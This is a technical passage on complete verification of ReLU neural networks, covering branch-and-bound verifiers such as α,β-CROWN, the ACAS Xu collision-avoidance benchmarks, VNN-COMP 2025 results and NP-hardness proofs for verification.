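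This casts some doubt on an earlier comparison of Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Katz and colleagues found that Gurobi ran out of time whenever it had to split, but they had given it an encoding with one very large constant in place of l and u. Tjeng and colleagues used tight bounds and found mixed-integer programming two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, so the loose encoding probably explains part of Gurobi's poor performance.

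The solver terminates because there are finitely many variables like d. Each split fixes one, and when all are fixed a linear program remains. The solver is also complete for other networks made of linear pieces, not just those with ReLUs. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections in residual networks are already linear. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, needs a 0-or-1 variable for each candidate and a rule that exactly one of these variables equals 1. The input set must be a polyhedron (a region with flat faces, such as a box) or a finite union of polyhedra.

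The practical benefit of completeness, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, is that users can settle more queries by waiting longer.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The leading verifiers now use *branch and bound*, which combines exact constraint solving with approximation. Albarghouthi's textbook treats the two as separate subjects. Li, Song and Li (2026) describe a version of the branch-and-bound loop in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

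1. Take a case from the list, starting with the whole problem.
2. Compute a cheap bound on the output. If the bound proves the property for this case, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the input where the bound is worst. If the output violates the property, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split an unstable ReLU and add both new cases to the list.
5. If the list is empty, report that the property holds.

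A mixed-integer solver also works by branch and bound, and it computes each bound by solving a linear program. But linear programming solvers mostly run on ordinary processors, and a hard query can produce many thousands of cases. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 competition according to Kaulen and colleagues, uses a bound that graphics processors can compute for thousands of cases at once.

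*Linear bound propagation* replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines into the equations, from the output back to the input, leaves a single linear function of the input. Its highest value over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the bottom.

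For the example, a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ α(x − 0.5) give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

The highest value over the range from −1 to 1 is 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. The best choice is α = 0.5, where x drops out and the limit is 0.75. This matches the triangle relaxation's answer without solving a linear program.

In a large network, α,β-CROWN improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that tightens the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early leaves the bound looser but still sound.

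The β in the name deals with splits. Suppose we want to prove that y never falls below −0.1. The upper line for the second unit is b ≤ (x + 1)/4. If the first ReLU is on, then a = x, so

y = x − b ≥ 0.75x − 0.25.

Over the original range this falls as low as −1, at x = −1, but this case includes only x ≥ 0. To use that restriction, the verifier subtracts βx from the right-hand side, for some β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0, the subtraction cannot raise the bound, so the bound remains valid. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel, leaving y ≥ −0.25. Each split adds one multiplier like β, which the verifier tunes together with the slopes.

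### When branch and bound is guaranteed to finish

Each split fixes one ReLU, so no chain of splits is longer than the number of ReLUs. Once every ReLU is fixed, the remaining case is linear. The search therefore always ends if the verifier can settle each of these linear cases exactly.

Gradient ascent alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the property is y ≤ 0.5 and the maximum of y is exactly 0.5. The tuning might stop at a bound of 0.5000001, and with no ReLU left to split, the verifier could not prove the property. A complete verifier needs an exact method, such as linear programming, for cases like this. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight bounds already computed.

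Some verifiers split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, which works well when a network has few inputs. Unless they finish with an exact method, the splitting can go on forever. In the example, interval arithmetic on a piece of width w to the right of x = 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5 + w. This proves y ≤ 0.6 there once the pieces are at most 0.1 wide, but it would never prove y ≤ 0.5, however narrow the pieces.

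Smooth functions are harder to handle. α,β-CROWN accepts networks with the S-shaped sigmoid function, like the one in Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network, and it can split the curve into sections to get closer bounds. But each section is still curved, so the argument from finitely many linear cases does not apply. PyRAT, another verifier in the 2025 competition, is likewise complete only for ReLU-based networks, according to its developers.

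### Clip-and-Verify

Linear bound propagation needs a range for the input of every hidden unit, because the upper line depends on the range's endpoints, l and u. Recomputing these ranges after every split takes a lot of computation, since a network has far more hidden units than outputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing verifiers therefore kept the ranges computed at the start.

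In the example, this keeps the first split from improving the lower bound on y. The best bound before any split is −0.25. With the first ReLU on, it is still −0.25, as calculated earlier with β. With the first ReLU off, y = −b, and the old upper line for b again gives −0.25. The verifier therefore has to split the second ReLU too before it can prove y ≥ −0.1.

Clip-and-Verify uses the split to shrink the input range and then updates the ranges inside the network, so one split is now enough to prove the property. If the first ReLU is on, x runs only from 0 to 1. The input to the second unit then runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and its upper line becomes b ≤ x/2. So y = x − b is at least x/2, which is never negative. If the first ReLU is off, x is at most 0, so the second unit is off as well and y is 0.

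In a deep network, a split restricts the input to a unit several layers in, rather than directly restricting the network's own inputs. Linear bound propagation has already bounded every unit by a linear function of those inputs, so the split implies linear inequalities on them. Zhou and colleagues use these inequalities in two ways.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, and a split implies that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every permitted point, so both inputs now range from 0 to 0.5. This takes only a short formula for each input. *Complete clipping* uses the inequality directly when it bounds each hidden unit. If a unit's input is x₁ + x₂, relaxed clipping gives an upper bound of 1, while complete clipping gives 0.5.

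With a single inequality, complete clipping reduces the linear program for each unit to a search over one multiplier. The graph of the bound against that multiplier consists of straight segments, so the method can find the exact optimum by sorting the points where the segments meet. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time and may stop a little short of the best bound. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, the method was over 880 times faster than the solver Gurobi, with similar accuracy, even though they stopped Gurobi after ten iterations.

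A verifier can also use the property itself to clip the input range, removing inputs that cannot violate it. With α = 0, the bound on the example network is y ≤ (x + 1)/2, so only inputs above 0.2 could violate y ≤ 0.6. On the range from 0.2 to 1, the first unit is always on, and y ≤ 0.5 follows without a split. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping removed up to 96% of the cases in some instances. The version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2025 competition included clipping.

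### Choosing which ReLU to split

The choice of which ReLU to split can matter as much as the bound. If the verifier had split the second ReLU of the example first and kept its original ranges, the upper limit on y would have stayed at 0.75 in both cases.

Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose which ReLU to split. For each ReLU, they measure how far the upper line lies above the true function at that input, and multiply the gap by the unit's influence on the bound. At x = 0.5, the relaxation puts a at 0.75 when its true value is 0.5, a gap of 0.25. The bound on y uses the lower line for b, and Li and colleagues ignore gaps below the ReLU because tuning the slopes can already reduce them. Their rule therefore splits the first ReLU, which finishes the proof.

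Their results on CIFAR-10 classifiers are mixed. On a deep network, the average number of splits fell from 1,699 with a standard rule to 8 with theirs. On a wide network, the median fell from 5 to 4, but the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few queries became much harder. On both networks, a slower rule that tries several splits before choosing one needed fewer splits on average than either of the other rules.

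### Learning from cases already settled

When a verifier proves that a case contains no counterexample, it can often use that fact elsewhere in the search. In the example, the first ReLU cannot be off while the second is on, since x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. If d and e are the 0-or-1 variables for the two units, the inequality e ≤ d excludes this combination everywhere. Researchers call such an inequality a *cut*. α,β-CROWN and Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, both derive cuts from the cases they have settled.

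In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) fix each unstable ReLU on and then off before the search begins. Each time, they use a quick computation to tighten the bounds and record which other units this forces on or off. They use these facts to rule out cases and to shorten cuts, since a cut that involves fewer units excludes more combinations.

Adding the method to Marabou raised the number of proofs on three benchmarks from 99 to 124, 102 to 137 and 242 to 266. On the third benchmark, which consists of text classifiers, Marabou found 575 counterexamples with the method and 596 without it. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to the changed search order, which can by chance delay a case that contains a counterexample. α,β-CROWN gained less, with one to four extra proofs on each of four benchmarks. It runs an attack on the network before it starts splitting,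 and in those tests the attack alone found every reported counterexample.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse the combinations of on and off units that a verifier ruled out in earlier queries. To find the largest radius at which an image is robust, a verifier has to test many radii on the same network. If a combination contains no counterexample within distance 0.1 of the image, it contains none within 0.05 either, so a later query at 0.05 can skip it. The reverse does not hold, because the larger region may contain new counterexamples.

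The same rule applies to output conditions. A combination excluded while proving y ≤ 0.6 stays excluded for y ≤ 0.7, since any input that violates y ≤ 0.7 also violates y ≤ 0.6. The verifier may have to reopen it for y ≤ 0.4. In the example, the proof of y ≤ 0.6 excludes the case where the first ReLU is on, but that case contains x = 0.5, the counterexample to y ≤ 0.4.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou and measured an average speed-up of 1.35 times when searching for robustness radii. The average speed-up was 1.92 times when the verifier had to divide hard queries into smaller input regions. The method suits this use particularly well because everything the verifier has learned about a region still holds in the smaller regions within it.

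All of these methods keep the verifier sound and complete, because they discard only inputs and cases that a proof has already cleared.

### Affine-image propagation

The methods so far suit the maximum norm, where the permitted inputs form a box. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, the permitted inputs form a ball, and enclosing it in a box adds a large volume of inputs that exceed the limit. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image.

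An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, reduced this waste by using ellipsoids (stretched balls) alongside boxes. But it could only describe ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes, and a layer's weights usually tilt an ellipsoid as well as stretch it. SDP-CROWN therefore had to enclose a narrow, tilted ellipsoid in a much wider aligned one.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the description "Wx + b, for every x in the ball", which captures the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs exactly. Later layers inherit the errors of earlier ones, but the weights add no further error of this kind. Using the description exactly would require a computationally intensive optimisation over large matrices, so Chiu and colleagues substitute a stricter condition that takes less computation to check. The resulting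 bounds are somewhat looser but still sound.

The improvement is largest for networks whose training did not limit how steeply their scores can change. For one adversarially trained digit classifier and a radius of 0.25, branch and bound with the new bounds verified 96.5% of test images within 150 seconds each, compared with 2.5% with the older β-CROWN bounds. Attacks showed that no sound verifier could exceed 98.5%, so at most 2% of the images remained undecided.

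A ball has a curved surface, so linear programming cannot solve its fully split cases. In each case, the verifier must find the extreme value of a linear function over a ball with flat slices cut off. This problem is still convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a false optimum. The argument from finitely many cases therefore also works for Euclidean distance, provided that the verifier can solve these convex problems exactly.

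## What complete verifiers have proved, and about which networks

The best-known results from a complete verifier concern 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to them in 2017. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas other dedicated tools had until then handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Researchers still test new verifiers on the same networks and properties, which makes it possible to measure how much faster verification has become.

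### The aircraft networks and their ten properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks are an early prototype of a replacement that needs less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that such tests are not enough for a network, because it also gives advice in the infinitely many situations between those tested.

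The designers trained a separate network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and for left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). Unlike in the toy network, the lowest score determines the advice.

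The table lists the ten properties and Reluplex's results. The fourth column gives the fraction of a network's input domain that each property covers, calculated from the property's numerical ranges.

| No. | Situation | Required output | Share of domain | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 2 in 10,000 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
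| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst-scoring option | 2 in 10,000 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Anything but "clear of conflict" | 2.5 in 100 million | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying the same way but slower | Anything but "clear of conflict" | 0 (one angle is fixed) | Proved for 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | 6 in a billion | Proved for 1 |
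| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 5 in 10,000 | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | All of it | Timed out on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 in 1,000 | Refuted for 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 3 in 100 million | Proved for 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advice strong left | "Clear of conflict" | 3 in 100,000 | Proved for 1 |

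Reluplex checked 171 combinations of a property and a network. It proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 it settled took about ten days of computing in total. Property 6 took 50 hours on one network.

The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault. The network neither continued its earlier advice nor indicated that there was no conflict, and its output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

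The 35 counterexamples to property 2 had no such consequence. They showed that the networks can rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. If so, the counterexamples were valid, but the property was a poor description of what the designers wanted.

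The proved properties are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. Property 6 seems to cover every distant intruder, but its formal version includes only intruders whose heading is within about 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the aircraft's own. Property 5 has the same restriction. For any one network, the proofs cover less than 0.1% of the input domain in total. Volume is a crude measure of importance here too, since some situations matter far more than others, but the proofs leave the network's advice unchecked in almost all of them. Only property 7 covered the whole domain, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

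### Local robustness of one aircraft network

Katz and colleagues also chose five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks and checked local robustness around each at five distances from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Point | Largest distance proved robust | Smallest distance with a counterexample | Time for all five distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 s |
| 2 | 0.1 | None | About 7,400 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | None | 1,452 s |
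| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 s |
| 5 | 0.1 | None | 20,462 s |

Proofs took much longer as the distance grew. At point 5, Reluplex took 6 seconds at distance 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 at 0.1. Because the network has five inputs, the largest box has 100,000 times the volume of the smallest, and its proof took about 2,400 times as long.

Finding a counterexample can be quicker than proving that none exists, because the search can stop at the first one. At point 1, Reluplex found a counterexample at distance 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove that there were none within 0.025.

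### The same properties in 2025

The annual verification competition still includes the ten properties. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the others on one network, which makes 186 queries. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, settled every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

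These results include the five queries on which Reluplex had timed out. Property 7 is false, because in some situations the network advises a strong turn even though the vertical separation is large. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds, about six of which were start-up time. For property 6, nnenum took 4.7 seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex. Part of that improvement comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

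The 47 counterexamples represent fewer than 47 faults. Most concern property 2. Six concern properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. Those networks apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so advising no turn may be reasonable.

### Why the proofs did not rule out collisions

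Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in a loop with the aircraft's motion and found unsafe behaviour. This is consistent with the 2017 proofs, because each proof concerns a single output and a collision results from a sequence of them.

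A network can satisfy property 3 and still give its warning too late. The property applies when the intruder is at most 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft are approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet, whereas *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) defines a near mid-air collision, for a related system, as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

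A sequence of advice can also fail even when each piece looks reasonable. Suppose a network advises a left turn, and the change of course leads to advice to turn right. If the advice keeps alternating, the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies more or less straight towards the intruder. None of the ten properties rules this out in general. The previous advice also determines which of the 45 networks gives the next advice, so a proof about one network cannot show how the whole family behaves.

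A verifier can rule out collisions by tracking every possible situation through time. It computes every piece of advice the network could give, then every position the aircraft could reach by the next decision, and repeats this until the aircraft have passed each other. Any approximation in one step enlarges the set of situations the next step must cover. Katz, Corso and colleagues used this method for their taxiing aircraft.

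Sasaki and colleagues describe a yearly comparison of tools for such problems. One of its twelve problems, VerticalCAS, resembles ACAS Xu but advises climbs and descents. It uses nine networks, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs, and gives new advice every second. In another, a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units must keep a car at a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. The network runs every tenth of a second, so the analysis has to pass through it 50 times. Most verification research still examines networks in isolation, and Sasaki and colleagues call reasoning about how networks behave inside physical systems a key challenge.

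A property of a single step can sometimes guarantee safety forever. Suppose a designer describes a set S of safe states, and a verifier proves that the controller moves the system from any state in S to another state in S. A system that starts in S then stays in S, and so stays safe. The ten aircraft properties don't give this guarantee, because the aircraft can leave the region that a property covers.

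The 2025 competition included twelve problems of this kind, in a benchmark called cersyve. Each problem combines the controller, the equations of motion and a function that marks the safe states into one network with two to six inputs. The verifier must check every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN proved the required properties in six problems and found counterexamples in the other six. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and a proof is only as reliable as the equations of motion built into them.

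### Measuring how much a defence helps

A complete verifier can also measure the exact effect of a defence. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples (2017)* tests adversarial training on a small digit classifier with three hidden layers of 24 units. For each of ten images, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels.

Each of these 90 searches started from an adversarial example that a strong attack had found. The researchers then used Reluplex to check whether another existed within some smaller distance. If it found one, they tried a smaller distance still. If it proved there was none, they tried a distance between the one it had ruled out and that of the closest example so far. Repeating this can determine the size of the smallest successful change to any desired precision. Many searches ran out of time, especially on the network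 without adversarial training.

| Network | Searches finished | Average change found by the attack | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

Different searches finished on each network, so the last column does not compare the two fairly. For the 35 searches that finished on both, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so by this measure adversarial training made the attacker's task about 4.2 times as hard. The paper calls this an improvement of 423%, but the increase is 323%.

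The attack alone would have given nearly the same ratio, since the average change it found on those 35 searches rose from 0.042 to 0.18. The verifier added a guarantee that no future attack could find smaller changes than the verifier had. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had no such guarantee.

The average over the 35 searches includes 7 in which adversarial training made the network less robust, reducing the smallest successful change by 12.8% on average. The 35 searches may also not be typical of the full 90, since they exclude every case that was too hard for Reluplex on at least one of the two networks.

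In the searches that finished, the smallest changes were on average about 12% smaller than the attack's on both networks. The attack sometimes missed the closest adversarial example because it followed the gradient towards another nearby one. Starting the attack from random points near the image helped little, but it found the closest example when it started slightly in that example's direction.

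These exact results apply only to one tiny architecture and ten images. The researchers suggest using such networks to screen defences, reasoning that a defence that fails on large problems will probably also fail on small ones. If that is right, a defence that works on the small network is more likely to work on larger ones, although the proof does not extend to them.

### Network sizes in the 2025 competition

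The 2025 competition compared seven tools on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main part, or 95%. Of those 2,699 queries, 1,080 concern the small safeNLP text filters, which have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Without those queries, its share is 92%.

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results for the aircraft networks and several kinds of image classifier. A query counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

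| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Input set for each query | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed, up to the whole domain | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | A given set of images | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
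| TinyImageNet classifier (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to one image | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every value | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one value and all values of one image | 17 | 1 | 100% |

Organisers removed some queries from several benchmarks beforehand, so the percentages don't estimate how many ordinary images a verifier can certify. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a simple version of linear bound propagation could verify. About 18% of the remaining CIFAR-100 queries had known adversarial examples. The organisers kept these queries to catch verifiers that wrongly report proofs.

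For the vision transformers, they removed the easy proofs and every image on which an attack succeeded, using 1,000 starting points per image. The remaining queries were therefore hard both to prove and to refute. All 125 solved queries were proved, and some of the 75 unsolved ones might need only a little more than the limit of 100 seconds per query.

A verifier can also solve a high share of queries mostly by finding counterexamples. For the fully connected image classifiers, α,β-CROWN refuted 131 properties and proved 22. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers, it refuted 43 of 45 and proved none. These counterexamples are useful to anyone about to rely on the networks. But they aren't evidence that verifiers can prove robustness for networks of that size, because an attack can find counterexamples in networks far too large for any proof.

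Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the competition's second-best result on it, by nnenum, was 15 of 18. Some of the VGG16 queries let only a few of the 150,528 input values change. If just one value can change, few ReLUs can switch between on and off, so a verifier has few cases to split, however many weights the network has. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters, but all 3,072 of their input values can change at once, and the organisers had already discarded the easy images.

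How a network computes a function can affect verification as much as the function itself does. The Relusplitter benchmark includes queries on existing networks and on rewritten versions that give the same outputs but have more ReLUs of uncertain sign. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries, and PyRAT, the next-best tool, solved 35%.

Proofs over wide input ranges are also possible for fairly large networks if the number of inputs is small. In one benchmark of randomly generated networks with two inputs, every query covers all values of both inputs from −2 to 2. The networks have up to 67 million parameters, although many of those are zero. Five tools solved all 32 queries, proving that the property holds in 15 of them.

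A more practical example is a set of networks for computer systems, with up to 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs. Some predict where a database has stored a record, and the error in the predicted position must stay within a limit for every key in a given range. Others must give a larger output for a larger input, a property that compares two runs of the network. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, and NeuralSAT, in second place, proved 120.

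The competition's newer results may have moved these limits. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the presentation of the 2026 results for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are difficult for verifiers even when small. The two in the competition's transformer benchmark have two and three layers. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one of the usual transformer operations with a simpler one. The networks label only about 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a proof that a label stays constant is less useful than it would be for a more accurate classifier.

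These results are also not complete verification in the strict sense. A transformer's layers use softmax to set how much weight each part of the input gets. Because softmax is curved, a verifier may never settle some queries. The 125 proofs still hold for the images they cover, as long as the verifier is sound.

Verifiers may have given exact answers about larger transformers too. Another benchmark joins a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance to one that estimates the distance from the picture. Its networks range from 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some include a vision transformer, though Kaulen and colleagues do not give the transformer's size. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT solved all 21 queries. Each query has only five inputs, confined to small ranges, so the task is much easier than verifying a network when every pixel of an image can change.

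None of the 25 benchmarks requires a proof about a language model. The safeNLP filters come closest, but they have about 4,000 parameters, while widely used language models have billions. The proofs also don't cover the language model that supplies the filters' inputs.

Some tools offer a weaker guarantee for networks that exact methods cannot handle. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the network on samples from the input set and derives a statement about its outputs that holds with a given probability. The computation grows with the time it takes to run the network, so the method can handle very large networks. But the guarantee can hold even if the network fails on rare inputs, which are the ones an attacker would search for.

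## Why complete verification does not scale to large networks

The running time of every known complete verifier can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Computer scientists doubt that anyone will find one that avoids this, because the search for a counterexample is *NP-complete*. NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems.

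### Turning a logical formula into a network

To prove that a problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, researchers usually translate a known hard problem into it. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of *clauses*, all of which must be true. Each clause joins three *literals* with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

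If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, each variable becomes a network input x, and its negation becomes 1 − x. For each clause, Katz and colleagues use one ReLU to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − s),

where s is the sum of the three literals. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", s is x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃).

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | s | Output | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 − max(0, 1) = 0 | False |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 − max(0, 0) = 1 | True |
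| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 − max(0, −2) = 1 | True |

The ReLU keeps a clause's output at 1 even when more than one of its literals is true. The network then adds up the outputs for all m clauses, and the total is m only if every clause is true. A verifier that finds an input with total m has therefore found a way to make the formula true.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1. For example, the clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" cannot both be true. But at x = 0.5, both sums are 1.5, so both outputs are 1 and the total is 2, as if both clauses were true.

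Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to hold only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But every x from 0 to 1 passes, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = 0.5 gives 0. They used this expression instead:

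max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be 0 completes the proof. Katz and colleagues fixed the same error differently in a longer version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the counterexample as the evidence for a "yes", since a computer can run the network on it. But a real number can have endlessly many digits, and they gave no limit on how many a counterexample needs. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. Fixing these leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In a journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they deduce that if any counterexample exists, at least one has a length polynomial in the size of the problem.

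By the same argument, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. With no ReLUs, verification is a single linear program. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) adds that even for these linear networks, verification becomes at least as hard as an NP-complete problem if each weight can vary within a small range.

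### One hidden layer is enough

Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

y = (sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all variables) − (sum of max(0, 1 − sⱼ) over all clauses),

where each input runs from 0 to 1. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has 2n + m. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts 1 for every false clause. So y reaches n/2 only if the formula can be true.

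For the two-clause formula above, this gives

y = |x − ½| − max(0, 1 − 3x) − max(0, 3x − 2).

The output y has a highest value of 1/6, at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3. A verifier that proves y < ½ for every x from 0 to 1 has therefore proved that the formula can't be true. This construction uses the network's whole domain as the input set, so the result applies directly to proofs over all inputs.

Proving that a property holds for every input is *coNP-complete*, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Most researchers believe that some formulas that can never be true have no short proof of this. If so, some true properties of networks have no short proof either, and even a verifier that always chose the best ReLU to split would sometimes have to check an enormous number of cases.

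### Fewer inputs and approximate answers

A network can be hard to verify even if it has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how the computation needed depends on the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers k. A network with at most n ReLUs in each layer has at most roughly nᵏᵈ linear pieces, and a verifier can examine them one by one. With one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, this bound is about a million pieces for two inputs and 10³⁰ for ten.

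This simple method is provably close to the best possible in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when the number of inputs is fixed.

A deep network can be hard to verify even with a single input, because each layer can fold the input line. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing 30 copies of it takes 60 ReLUs and produces a zigzag of about a billion straight segments.

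Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer. They encode a list of true and false values as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The network first tests whether its input is close to a valid code, then reads the digits one at a time and checks the clauses. With one ReLU per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The cases of two and three ReLUs per layer are still open.

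This result depends on inputs with very many digits. If the single input were a pixel with 256 possible values, testing the network on all of them would be easy.

Approximating the answer can also be hard. Froese and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to estimate a network's highest output to within any fixed factor. In some cases it is hard even to tell whether that output is zero or positive, and an estimate within a fixed factor would settle this, because any multiple of zero is zero. Bournez and colleagues proved a similar result for estimating the lowest output to within a fixed amount. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to narrow networks that use certain smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

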